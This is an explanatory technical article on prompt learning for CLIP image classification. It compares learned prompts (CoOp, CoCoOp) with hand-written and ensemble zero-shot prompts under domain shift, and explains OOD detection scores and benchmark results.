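# When learned prompts for CLIP do worse than zero-shot CLIP under domain shift

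## How CLIP classifies images and what prompt learning changes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for measuring how well an image and a piece of text match. It can sort images into categories without any training on those categories. A user writes a short text, called a prompt, for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the prompt that best fits the image. Researchers call this zero-shot CLIP. The wording of the prompts strongly affects accuracy, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Prompt learning automates the search by replacing the words around the class name with vectors of numbers fitted to a few labelled images from the task, while leaving CLIP itself unchanged.

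The fitted vectors usually do better than hand-written words on images like the ones used for fitting. On other images, the hand-written words may do better, for example when a prompt fitted to photographs is used on sketches, or on animals that appeared in none of the training images. Which does better depends on what changed between training and use, and on whether the task is to name an image's class or to detect that the image belongs to none of the known classes.

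### CLIP's scoring rule

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in more similar directions and those of mismatched pairs in less similar ones.

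The measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1. To classify an image $x$ into one of $K$ classes, CLIP computes the image vector $f$ and one text vector $w_i$ per class, and takes the cosines $s_i = \cos(w_i, f)$. A softmax then turns the cosines into probabilities:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

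The temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences between cosines matter, and a low temperature magnifies small ones. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 with three class texts, and $\tau = 0.01$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 28, 26 and 25. Relative to the first class, the exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 1.185, so the first class gets a probability of 1/1.185, or about 84%. The other two get about 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9%.

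The classes are ranked in the same order at both temperatures, so the temperature doesn't affect accuracy. It affects only how confident the output looks, which matters for training and for detecting unknown classes. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07 and with a floor of 0.01. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) gives a default multiplier of 100, which is a temperature of 0.01, for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP common in prompt learning studies.

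The usual hand-written prompt is "A photo of a {label}." It helps partly because class names can be ambiguous (a "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete) and partly because the texts in CLIP's training data are mostly sentences rather than single words. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues found that this template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

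The accuracy of zero-shot CLIP depends on which hand-written prompts it uses. With ViT-B/16, *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports 66.7% on ImageNet for a single hand-written prompt and 68.7% for an ensemble of them, so a learned prompt that beats the single prompt by one point is still worse than the ensemble. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also notes that CLIP's developers tuned the wording for each dataset knowing all of its test classes. This gives the baseline some advantage over a learned prompt trained on only half of the classes.

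### Context Optimization

Zhou and colleagues introduced Context Optimization (CoOp) in 2021. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen prompt learning methods for CLIP, starting with CoOp. Many of the later methods fix problems in CoOp.

1. Choose a number $M$ of context vectors, commonly 4 or 16. Each holds 512 numbers, the same size as the vectors that stand for ordinary words inside CLIP's text encoder.
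2. Give the vectors starting values, either small random numbers or the word vectors of "a photo of a".
3. For each class, place the context vectors before the word vector or vectors $c_i$ of the class name, giving the prompt $t_i = [v_1, \dots, v_M, c_i]$. Pass it through the text encoder to get the text vector $w_i$.
4. Take a labelled training image and compute the class probabilities with CLIP's usual formula.
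5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class.
6. Change the context vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat over the training images.

In the worked example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. The derivative of the loss with respect to each cosine is $(p_i - 1)/\tau$ for the correct class and $p_i/\tau$ for every other class. A training step therefore pushes the correct cosine up and the others down, most strongly for images that the current prompt misclassifies. The chain rule carries these derivatives from the cosines back through the text encoder to the context vectors. The encoder's weights are frozen, but the derivatives can still pass through it because those weights determine how a change in its input changes its output.

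Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class ("shots"), for up to 200 passes over the images. The learned vectors do not form a readable sentence. They looked up the vocabulary words nearest to the vectors for a dataset of pet photographs and found "fluffy" and "paw" among a good deal of nonsense.

Very little is being fitted. With $M=4$ there are 4 × 512 = 2,048 adjustable numbers, and with $M=16$ there are 8,192, against roughly 150 million in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. (The larger ViT-L/14 uses word vectors of 768 numbers, so the counts there are half as big again.)

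These counts are for shared context, where all classes use the same $M$ vectors. CoOp also has a class-specific version that learns a separate set for each class, which multiplies the count by $K$, to about 8.2 million parameters on ImageNet with $M=16$. With 16 shots, class-specific context did better than shared context on some specialised datasets, such as textures and satellite images. It mostly did worse below 8 shots, where there are too few examples to fit so many parameters.

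Shared vectors can also be used with classes absent from training, because the user can append any class name to them. There is no obvious way to do this with class-specific vectors, since none have been trained for the new class. However, when vectors are shared, every training step changes the text vectors of all classes at once, including classes with no training images.

### What fitting to the training images guarantees

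CoOp minimises the average loss over its training images. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, and use it as a stand-in for the risk, the expected loss over the whole population of images:

$$\hat{R}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(v; x_k, y_k), \qquad R(v) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(v; x, y)]$$

Here $v$ stands for the context vectors, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $n$ for the number of training images. The substitution assumes that training and test examples are i.i.d., meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, under this assumption, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as $n$ grows, so the model with the lowest training loss should also have close to the lowest loss on test images.

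For prompts this has a neat consequence. The phrase "a photo of a" is four word vectors, so it is one of the candidates that CoOp with $M=4$ searches through. If the search succeeds, the fitted vectors have a training loss no higher than that of the hand-written phrase. With enough images and no change of distribution, they should then be no worse on test images either, at least in cross-entropy, which tracks accuracy closely but not perfectly. (The argument is looser for prompts such as "a photo of a {label}, a type of pet", which put words after the class name, where this form of CoOp has no vectors.)

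Even without domain shift, the small number of training images is a weakness of prompt learning. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, 16 shots give 592 images and one shot gives 37, while the prompt has thousands of adjustable numbers. CoOp has still mostly worked well in practice. Across 11 datasets, with test images from the same source as the training images, Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of around 15 percentage points over hand-written prompts at 16 shots, using an older image encoder, ResNet-50. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images and 4.8 on ImageNet.

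A learned prompt can lose to a hand-written one even without a shift. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues reports 88.3% accuracy for CoOp and 90.1% for zero-shot CLIP on the classes CoOp was trained on. The earlier paper attributed CoOp's weak performance on Food101 to noisy training images, some with wrong labels. A loss under shift is therefore weak evidence against the i.i.d. assumption unless the same study also shows the learned prompt winning without the shift.

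When the test distribution $Q$ differs from the training distribution $P$, the risk gains a term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, separates it from the ordinary error of a finite sample. Written out for a prompt:

$$R_Q(v) = \hat{R}_P(v) + \big[R_P(v) - \hat{R}_P(v)\big] + \big[R_Q(v) - R_P(v)\big]$$

Training lowers the first term, and more data from $P$ shrinks the second. Neither directly reduces the third, so minimising average training loss may fail badly under shift, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns.

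However, the theory shows only that a fitted prompt may fail on $Q$, not that it must do worse than a hand-written one. The hand-written prompt's risk may rise just as much on $Q$, or more, and the theory doesn't determine which prompt has the lower $R_Q$. A fitted prompt can lose ten points of accuracy in moving from photographs to sketches and still be the better of the two. CoOp mostly kept its lead over hand-written prompts when Zhou and colleagues tested it on altered versions of ImageNet.

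### Two kinds of shift

$P$ and $Q$ can differ in two ways that have little to do with each other.

In a domain shift, the classes stay the same but the images change in how they look or how they were taken. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs sitting in front of grass that then has to label a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, while the distribution of labels given an image, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Many papers call this covariate shift. The training images come from the source domain, and the test images come from the target domain.

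In a new-class shift, the classes change. The same survey gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. Neither label is right, although the picture may look a lot like the training images. The common name for this is semantic shift, but *From Approximation to Emergence* uses that phrase for a change in a hidden nuisance or mechanism.

New classes can be tested in two ways, and a prompt could do well on one test and badly on the other. If the user supplies the new class names, the test measures how accurately the model chooses among them. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2022 by training a prompt on half of a dataset's classes and testing it on the other half, so a prompt trained on scenes such as "arrival gate" and "cathedral" had to recognise "wind farm". If the user does not supply the new names, every available answer is wrong, and the model should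 flag the image instead of labelling it.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for all of this, which causes confusion. For example, the prompt learning paper *CoDoL* (2025) aims at "OOD generalization", meaning accuracy when locations, times or measuring conditions change. Another, *FA* (2025), aims at "OOD detection", meaning deciding whether an image belongs to any of the learned classes. A claim that prompt learning helps or hurts "out-of-distribution performance" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which test was used. It is safer to call the first problem "domain shift" and use "OOD detection" only for the second.

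Whether a class is unknown or a domain is new depends on the task, not on CLIP's training data. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an unknown class as one that is missing from the task's list of names. Fox is therefore an unknown class in a dog-and-cat task, even though CLIP's 400 million training pairs may include thousands of foxes. Likewise, sketches are a new domain for a prompt fitted to photographs, even if CLIP's encoders have already processed many sketches.

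### Measuring accuracy and detection

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of known-class images that a model labels correctly. Studies differ on whether to count known-class images from other domains. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) include them in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their wildlife dataset, for example, a photograph of a known species is still ID when it comes from a camera at a new location. Other studies test only on images from the source domain.

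OOD detection needs a score that is high for known classes and low for unknown ones. CLIP has no built-in answer of "none of these". Its probabilities always add up to 100% over the class names it receives, so a picture of a tree will come out as some kind of bird if birds are the only options. Ming and colleagues proposed the maximum concept matching (MCM) score, the largest softmax probability over the known class names:

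$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

An image counts as known if its score is at or above a threshold $\lambda$, and as unknown otherwise. The score is computed with the same formula as classification, usually at a different temperature. Ming and colleagues set $\tau = 1$ by default, a hundred times the value CLIP uses for classification, so scores are barely above $1/K$. With 100 classes, their threshold was about 0.011.

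The change of temperature does more than rescale the scores. CLIP's cosines differ from one another by only a few hundredths, and at $\tau = 1$ the score is then very nearly $\frac{1}{K}(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over all known classes. In effect it measures how far the best match stands above the average match. At $\tau = 0.01$ the score depends mostly on how far the best match stands above its closest rivals. Two images can change places as a result. In this invented case the known classes are husky, malamute and cat:

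| Image | Cosines | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (known) | 0.28, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.343 |
| Fox (unknown) | 0.25, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.338 |

At the low temperature, the fox looks more like a known animal than the husky does, because the model splits the husky's probability between "husky" and "malamute". At the high temperature, the husky correctly looks more like a known animal than the fox does.

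Comparing the best match with the others helps on large tasks. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, and a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, Ming and colleagues found that the highest cosine alone let through 69% of unknown-class images, while the MCM score let through 43%. They found no single temperature that was best for every task, and Ming and Li say that $\tau$ needs tuning on each dataset. Ming and Li call the score at CLIP's default temperature MSP, but the earlier paper uses that name for a score from a differently trained classifier. Detection results from two studies are comparable only if the temperature matches. CoOp's training loss uses CLIP's low temperature, while the MCM score for the fitted prompt is usually computed at a high one.

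Two numbers summarise how well a score separates known-class images from unknown-class ones. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen known-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown-class image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four known-class images score 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and three unknown-class images score 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30. The first two known-class images each score higher than all three unknown-class images, the third scores higher than two of them, and the fourth scores higher than one. The known-class image therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%.

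FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unknown-class images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known-class images pass. Lower is better. With only four known images, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.40. Two of the three unknown images score above that, so FPR95 is 67%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the known images with the lowest scores. If the lowest-scoring known image had scored 0.55 instead of 0.40, AUROC would have risen from 75% to 83%, and FPR95 would have halved to 33%. A prompt that gives low scores to a small group of known images, such as those from an unfamiliar domain, can therefore look much worse on FPR95 than on AUROC.

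## Prompts trained on ImageNet and tested on its variants

The debate about learned prompts and domain shift began with a test in the paper that introduced CoOp. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues fitted prompts to ImageNet, using 16 images from each of its 1,000 classes, and then applied the same prompts to four other test sets with classes from ImageNet. They found that CoOp "enhances CLIP's robustness to distribution shifts". This surprised them, because a prompt fitted to one kind of image may pick up accidental features of that kind.

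The four test sets shift the images in different ways:

- **ImageNetV2** has 10,000 photographs of all 1,000 classes. Its makers followed ImageNet's original collection process but drew on other sources.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50,889 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 photographs from 200 of the classes, chosen because a standard image classifier got them wrong.
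- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, also from 200 classes.

ImageNetV2 barely changes how the images look, and ImageNet-A mainly changes how hard the photographs are to classify. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the medium. Of these two, only ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, so it is the cleanest test of domain shift in the group.

### Where CoOp won and lost

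Zhou and colleagues tested two convolutional image encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and two transformer encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. For each encoder, they trained one prompt with 16 context vectors and one with 4. The zero-shot baseline always used the prompt "a photo of a {label}." The table shows CoOp's accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points.

| Encoder | M | ImageNet (source) | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
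|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | +4.77 | +3.77 | −0.58 | +0.47 | −1.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | +5.15 | +4.06 | +1.35 | +1.41 | +0.60 |
| ResNet-101 | 16 | +4.98 | +3.85 | +0.37 | +0.84 | −1.38 |
| ResNet-101 | 4 | +4.36 | +3.79 | +1.69 | +1.55 | +0.60 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | +4.80 | +3.29 | −0.38 | +1.05 | −1.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | +4.29 | +3.45 | +0.66 | +1.77 | −0.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | +5.19 | +3.35 | +0.56 | +0.64 | +0.36 |
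| ViT-B/16 | 4 | +5.00 | +3.73 | +1.74 | +2.16 | +1.18 |

CoOp is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP in 26 of the 32 comparisons on target sets. All six losses are on Sketch or ImageNet-R, and five of them come from 16-vector prompts. With ResNet-50, for example, the 16-vector prompt scores 32.74% on Sketch, against 33.32% for the hand-written prompt, and 54.96% on ImageNet-R, against 56.00%.

These losses don't show in an average over the four target sets, because the large gains on ImageNetV2 outweigh them. On that average, CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP with every encoder at both prompt lengths. When ImageNetV2 is left out of the average, the 16-vector prompts fall 0.1 to 0.4 points below zero-shot CLIP for three of the four encoders. The 4-vector prompts stay ahead for all four, by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

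Both prompts are tested on the same images, so the sampling error in the difference between their accuracies depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If we assume this happens on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points on Sketch and 0.18 on ImageNet-R. The one loss at $M=4$, 0.21 points, could then easily be due to sampling error. The other losses would be hard to explain that way, although this calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

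A later replication covers that gap for three of the encoders. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Kronecker Context Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, trained their own 16-vector CoOp prompts with three random seeds on every encoder except ResNet-50. CoOp lost to zero-shot CLIP in 3 of 12 comparisons, and they were the same three as before:

| Encoder and test set | CoOp minus zero-shot, 2021 | CoOp minus zero-shot, 2024 |
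|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-R | −1.38 | −1.35 |
| ViT-B/32, Sketch | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-R | −1.54 | −1.51 |

So the losses are small but repeatable. The 2021 table also probably contains a misprint. It gives ResNet-101's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as 61.62%, but another table in the same paper gives 61.26%, and Ding and colleagues got 61.27% in the rerun. If 61.26% is right, CoOp's gains on ImageNet with that encoder are 0.36 points larger than shown above.

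### A smaller gain is not a loss

With ViT-B/16 and 16 context vectors, CoOp beats the hand-written prompt by 5.19 points on ImageNet but by only 0.56 points on Sketch, where it labels about 285 more of the 50,889 images correctly. With ResNet-50, it labels about 295 fewer sketches correctly than the hand-written prompt does.

The two findings are easy to confuse because "robust" can mean either having high accuracy on the shifted data or losing little accuracy under the shift. From ImageNet to Sketch, the hand-written prompt's accuracy falls 20.58 points, from 66.73% to 46.15%, and the learned prompt's falls 25.21 points, from 71.92% to 46.71%. The learned prompt loses 4.63 points more, but it started 5.19 points ahead, so it still leads by 0.56 points on Sketch.

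CoOp is usually more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted images, which is what Zhou and colleagues meant by calling it more robust. But it is less robust when measured by the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to the target set. That drop is larger for CoOp in all 32 comparisons, because its gain over zero-shot CLIP is always smaller on the target set than on ImageNet.

Later descriptions of CoOp often use the second meaning or compare CoOp with newer methods. Ding and colleagues write that CoOp "lags significantly on the target domains" and attribute this to an excessive focus on the source. In their results, CoOp does trail most of the other learned prompts on the target domains, but it beats zero-shot CLIP in nine of the twelve comparisons.

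The gain from learned prompts may shrink partly because some variants have fewer classes, not only because the images change. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, CLIP picks from 200 class names instead of 1,000. If a learned prompt mainly helps CLIP tell similar classes apart, it helps less when many of those classes are removed. This can't explain the result on ImageNet-Sketch, where all 1,000 classes remain and the gain still nearly disappears.

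### The effect of prompt length

The shorter prompt does better in 15 of 16 comparisons on the target sets. The exception is ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2, where it trails by 0.06 points. Averaged over the four encoders, the gain over zero-shot CLIP changes as follows:

| M | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +3.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| 4 | +3.8 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

On ImageNet itself, however, the longer prompt did better with three of the four encoders, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It also did better on average over the 11 datasets on which Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp without a domain shift.

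They suggest that the short prompt overfits less because it has fewer trainable parameters. But the longer prompt mostly does better on new ImageNet images, where it should do worse if it had overfitted by merely memorising its 16,000 training images. It seems to have learned something that holds for ImageNet photographs in general but is of little use for sketches and paintings.

Someone with only ImageNet-like images to validate on would choose the longer prompt for three of the four encoders. With ResNet-101, the longer prompt scores 0.62 points higher on ImageNet but turns a gain of 0.60 on ImageNet-R into a loss of 1.38.

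The starting values of the vectors seem to matter much less. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues trained another 4-vector prompt on ViT-B/16, starting from the word vectors of "a photo of a" instead of the random numbers that the earlier experiments used by default. It averaged 59.28% over the four target sets, compared with 59.38% for the 2021 prompt.

### One hand-written prompt or eighty

The prompt "A photo of a {label}." describes a sketch or a sculpture awkwardly, and zero-shot CLIP can do better. An ensemble of prompts can include templates for images other than ordinary photographs, such as "a origami [CLASS]", which Zhou and colleagues quote. In 2021 they compared CoOp with an ensemble on ImageNet, and CoOp scored 2.5 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the encoder. They did not make this comparison on the four variants.

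The missing comparison appeared a year later, when Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a method that adjusts the prompt separately for each test image. Among their baselines was the ensemble of 80 templates from CLIP's developers. They also included CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), a successor to CoOp in which a small network shifts the context vectors to suit each image. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

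| Encoder | Prompt | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | One hand-written | 66.73 | 60.86 | 46.09 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 57.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80 hand-written | 68.34 | 61.88 | 48.24 | 49.89 | 77.65 | 59.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | CoOp, M=4 | 71.51 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 | 59.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | CoCoOp, M=4 | 71.02 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 | 59.91 |
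| ResNet-50 | One hand-written | 58.16 | 51.41 | 33.37 | 21.83 | 56.15 | 40.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 80 hand-written | 59.81 | 52.91 | 35.48 | 23.24 | 60.72 | 43.09 |
| ResNet-50 | CoOp, M=4 | 63.33 | 55.40 | 34.67 | 23.06 | 56.60 | 42.43 |
| ResNet-50 | CoCoOp, M=4 | 62.81 | 55.72 | 34.48 | 23.32 | 57.74 | 42.82 |

CoOp's average lead over the single prompt disappears when the comparison is with the ensemble. With ViT-B/16, CoOp leads the single prompt by about 2.1 points but trails the ensemble by 0.14. With ResNet-50, it trails the ensemble by 0.66. The 0.14-point deficit is best read as a tie, because the two 4-vector CoOp prompts of 2021 and 2022 differ from each other by nearly as much. For comparison, *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports spreads of 0.1 to 0.2 points over five seeds for fine-tuned versions of CLIP, averaged over ImageNet and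 the same four variants.

CoOp beats the ensemble by more than two points on ImageNetV2 with both encoders, but loses to it on the other three sets. The losses are tiny on ImageNet-A (0.18 points with each encoder) and larger on ImageNet-R (2.44 and 4.12 points). CoOp therefore keeps its advantage on new photographs similar to ImageNet's but loses it when the medium changes. These results come from the shorter CoOp prompts, which transfer better. The 16-vector prompt of 2021 averaged 58.41% on the target sets with ViT-B/16, a full point below the ensemble.

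The single phrase "a photo of a" is the better baseline for testing whether training on ImageNet damages a prompt, because the ViT-B/16 prompt in the table started as that phrase. After training, its accuracy was higher on all four target sets. Shu and colleagues write in their abstract that training on domain-specific data reduces a model's ability to generalise to new domains, but their table doesn't support this when the trained prompt is compared with the untrained phrase.

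For someone deciding whether to train a prompt, the relevant baseline is the ensemble of 80 hand-written templates, which needs no labelled images. If the target images are renditions or sketches, the ensemble is a better choice than CoOp. However, CLIP's developers chose the templates with ImageNet in view, so the ensemble is not entirely independent of the source domain. The comparison is also between 80 hand-written prompts and a single learned one, and averaging several learned prompts might help as well.

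### CoCoOp on the same four sets

CoCoOp is slightly less accurate than CoOp on ImageNet, but its gains on the harder sets are larger than that loss. In the 2022 experiments with ViT-B/16, where both methods used the same prompt length and starting phrase, CoCoOp scored 0.49 points lower on ImageNet and 0.13 lower on ImageNetV2, but 0.76 higher on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.92 higher on ImageNet-A and 0.97 higher on ImageNet-R.

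Ding and colleagues also trained CoCoOp on their three encoders, and it beat zero-shot CLIP with the single hand-written prompt in all twelve comparisons, including the three in which CoOp did worse. On ImageNet-R with ViT-B/32, CoCoOp got 67.00%, zero-shot CLIP 66.23% and CoOp 64.72%. Prompt length probably explains part of the difference between CoCoOp and CoOp, because their CoOp used 16 vectors and their CoCoOp only four, initialized from "a photo of a". With ViT-B/16, their CoCoOp led CoOp by 1.91 points on ImageNet-Sketch, more than twice the margin in the matched 2022 experiment.

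With ViT-B/16, CoCoOp beats the ensemble by 0.49 points on average and wins on every target set except ImageNet-R. With ResNet-50, it trails by 0.27 points on average and loses clearly on both Sketch and ImageNet-R. Shu and colleagues conclude that learned prompts have no advantage over the ensemble under the larger shifts. This conclusion fits CoOp but is too strong for CoCoOp with ViT-B/16.

### The same numbers in newer papers

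CoOp is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still report its scores on these four sets. *MSGCoOp* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports target averages of 57.17% for zero-shot CLIP, 59.28% for CoOp and 60.41% for its own method, which averages three learned prompts and guides their training with class descriptions from a language model. *DynaPrompt* (2025), *SAMPLe* (2026) and *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) give the same average for CoOp. The *ProCAP* method reaches 60.58%, and the highest average in that paper's comparison is 60.86%, from another method published in 2026.

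The papers that agree on 59.28% all appear to repeat one experiment rather than replicate it. Abbas and colleagues state that they took their baseline results from the original publications. Wang and colleagues don't say so for this table, but all five of their CoOp accuracies match the 2022 paper to two decimals. The CoOp accuracies that Shu and colleagues print for ViT-B/16 are also identical to the 2022 ones, although they describe training the method themselves. Independent training runs hardly ever agree that closely. For example, the rerun by Ding and colleagues differs from the 2021 table in every CoOp figure, by between 0.01 and 0.43 points. That rerun is separate evidence, and its target average for CoOp with ViT-B/16 is lower, at 58.60%, as one would expect from 16 context vectors.

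Reusing old rows also preserves two choices that favour learned prompts. The first is to use only ViT-B/16, as Wang et al. and Abbas et al. both do. It is the only encoder in the 2021 table with which learned prompts never score below the hand-written prompt.

The second is the baseline, since neither paper includes the 80-template ensemble in its table for these sets. The method that scores 60.86% is 3.68 points above zero-shot CLIP with one prompt, but only 1.44 above the ensemble, which scores 59.42%. Of the ten learned-prompt methods that Abbas and colleagues list, only PromptSRC (2023) beats the ensemble on ImageNet-R, with 77.80% against 77.65%.

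Some other learned prompts fall further below the single prompt. *DiMPLe* (2025), a method that learns prompts for both encoders and tries to separate stable features from accidental ones, gets 44.07% on ImageNet-A, where zero-shot CLIP gets 47.77%. The same paper reports 25.5% for CoOp-OOD, a variant of CoOp meant to handle distribution shift. That result is poor evidence about domain shift, because CoOp-OOD already does much worse than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, its source domain, with 38.7% against 66.7%.

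## Accuracy when a prompt is trained in one set of domains and tested in another

The ImageNet tests measure only how prompts trained on ordinary photographs perform on other images. Other benchmarks are divided into domains that share the same classes, so a prompt can be trained on any domain and tested on any other.

| Benchmark | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
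| VLCS | 5 | Photographs from four older datasets: Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN, Pascal VOC |
| Office-Home | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs |
| DomainNet | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs, sketches |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals | Places where automatic cameras stand |

Most studies use a leave-one-domain-out design. On PACS, for example, they train a prompt on paintings, cartoons and sketches together and test it on photographs. They repeat this with each of the other domains held out and average the four accuracies. Because the prompt has to fit three quite different source domains at once, a feature that helps only on cartoons is less useful in training than it would be if all the training images were cartoons.

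### Training on several domains

Learned prompts usually win under this design, by a few points. These are leave-one-domain-out accuracies with ViT-B/16 from Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Shift Prompting for Generalization over Distributions*, from *CoDoL*, and from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *StylePrompter*:

| Source | Prompt | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
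| Xiao and colleagues | Zero-shot | 96.13 | 81.43 | 80.35 | 54.08 |
| | CoOp | 96.45 | 82.51 | 82.12 | 58.82 |
| | CoCoOp | 97.00 | 83.39 | 82.77 | 59.43 |
| *CoDoL* | Zero-shot | 95.81 | 80.57 | 78.57 | – |
| | CoOp | 97.00 | 82.98 | 81.12 | – |
| | CoCoOp | 96.73 | 83.59 | 80.70 | – |
| *StylePrompter* | Zero-shot | 96.1 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 57.7 |
| | CoCoOp | 96.8 | 82.2 | 84.9 | – |

In the results of Xiao and colleagues, CoOp is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on 16 of the 18 held-out domains. It is less accurate on the photographs and cartoons of PACS, by 0.24 and 0.39 points. *CoDoL* covers two encoders and adds a benchmark of handwritten and printed digits. In its results, CoOp is more accurate on 29 of 32 held-out domains. Two of the three losses are again on the PACS cartoons, and the largest of the three is 1.01 points.

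The reported zero-shot accuracies differ by almost as much as the learned prompts gain. On Office-Home, zero-shot accuracy ranges from 78.57% to 82.4% with the same encoder, and both CoOp results are below 82.4%. Prompt wording may explain part of this range. *StylePrompter* reports 79.7% on Office-Home for the bare class name and 82.4% for "a photo of a" plus the class name. On VLCS, the same change raises accuracy by 4.9 points. A two-point gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that training helped.

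*StylePrompter* makes a more demanding comparison because it tests CoCoOp against zero-shot CLIP with the better wording. Across three encoders and three benchmarks, CoCoOp is more accurate in six of nine comparisons. It gains 2.4 to 2.7 points on Office-Home, but it loses 0.2 points on VLCS with ResNet-50, and 1.0 on VLCS and 0.3 on PACS with the larger ViT-L/14. Training on several domains therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, but none of these losses is large.

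### Changes of scene

The domains of PACS and DomainNet differ mainly in artistic style, while those of DOSCO-2k (DOmain Shift in COntext) differ in the surroundings in which an object or action appears. A neural network trained to recognise places automatically identifies the domains in DOSCO-2k's seven datasets. Each dataset has 1,600 images for training and 400 for choosing the best version of the prompt. The test images show scenes absent from both sets.

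Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp and CoCoOp on it in an appendix to their 2021 paper, with four context vectors that started as "a photo of a". The results with ViT-B/16 were:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.4 | 32.4 | 30.4 |
| Cars | 64.9 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Caltech objects | 92.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Insects | 67.5 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| Mammals | 67.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
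| Pets | 87.4 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Actions | 66.1 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Average | 67.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

Across four encoders, CoOp has higher accuracy in 27 of 28 comparisons and CoCoOp in all 28. CoOp's accuracy is lower only on pets with ResNet-50, at 83.8% against 84.0%.

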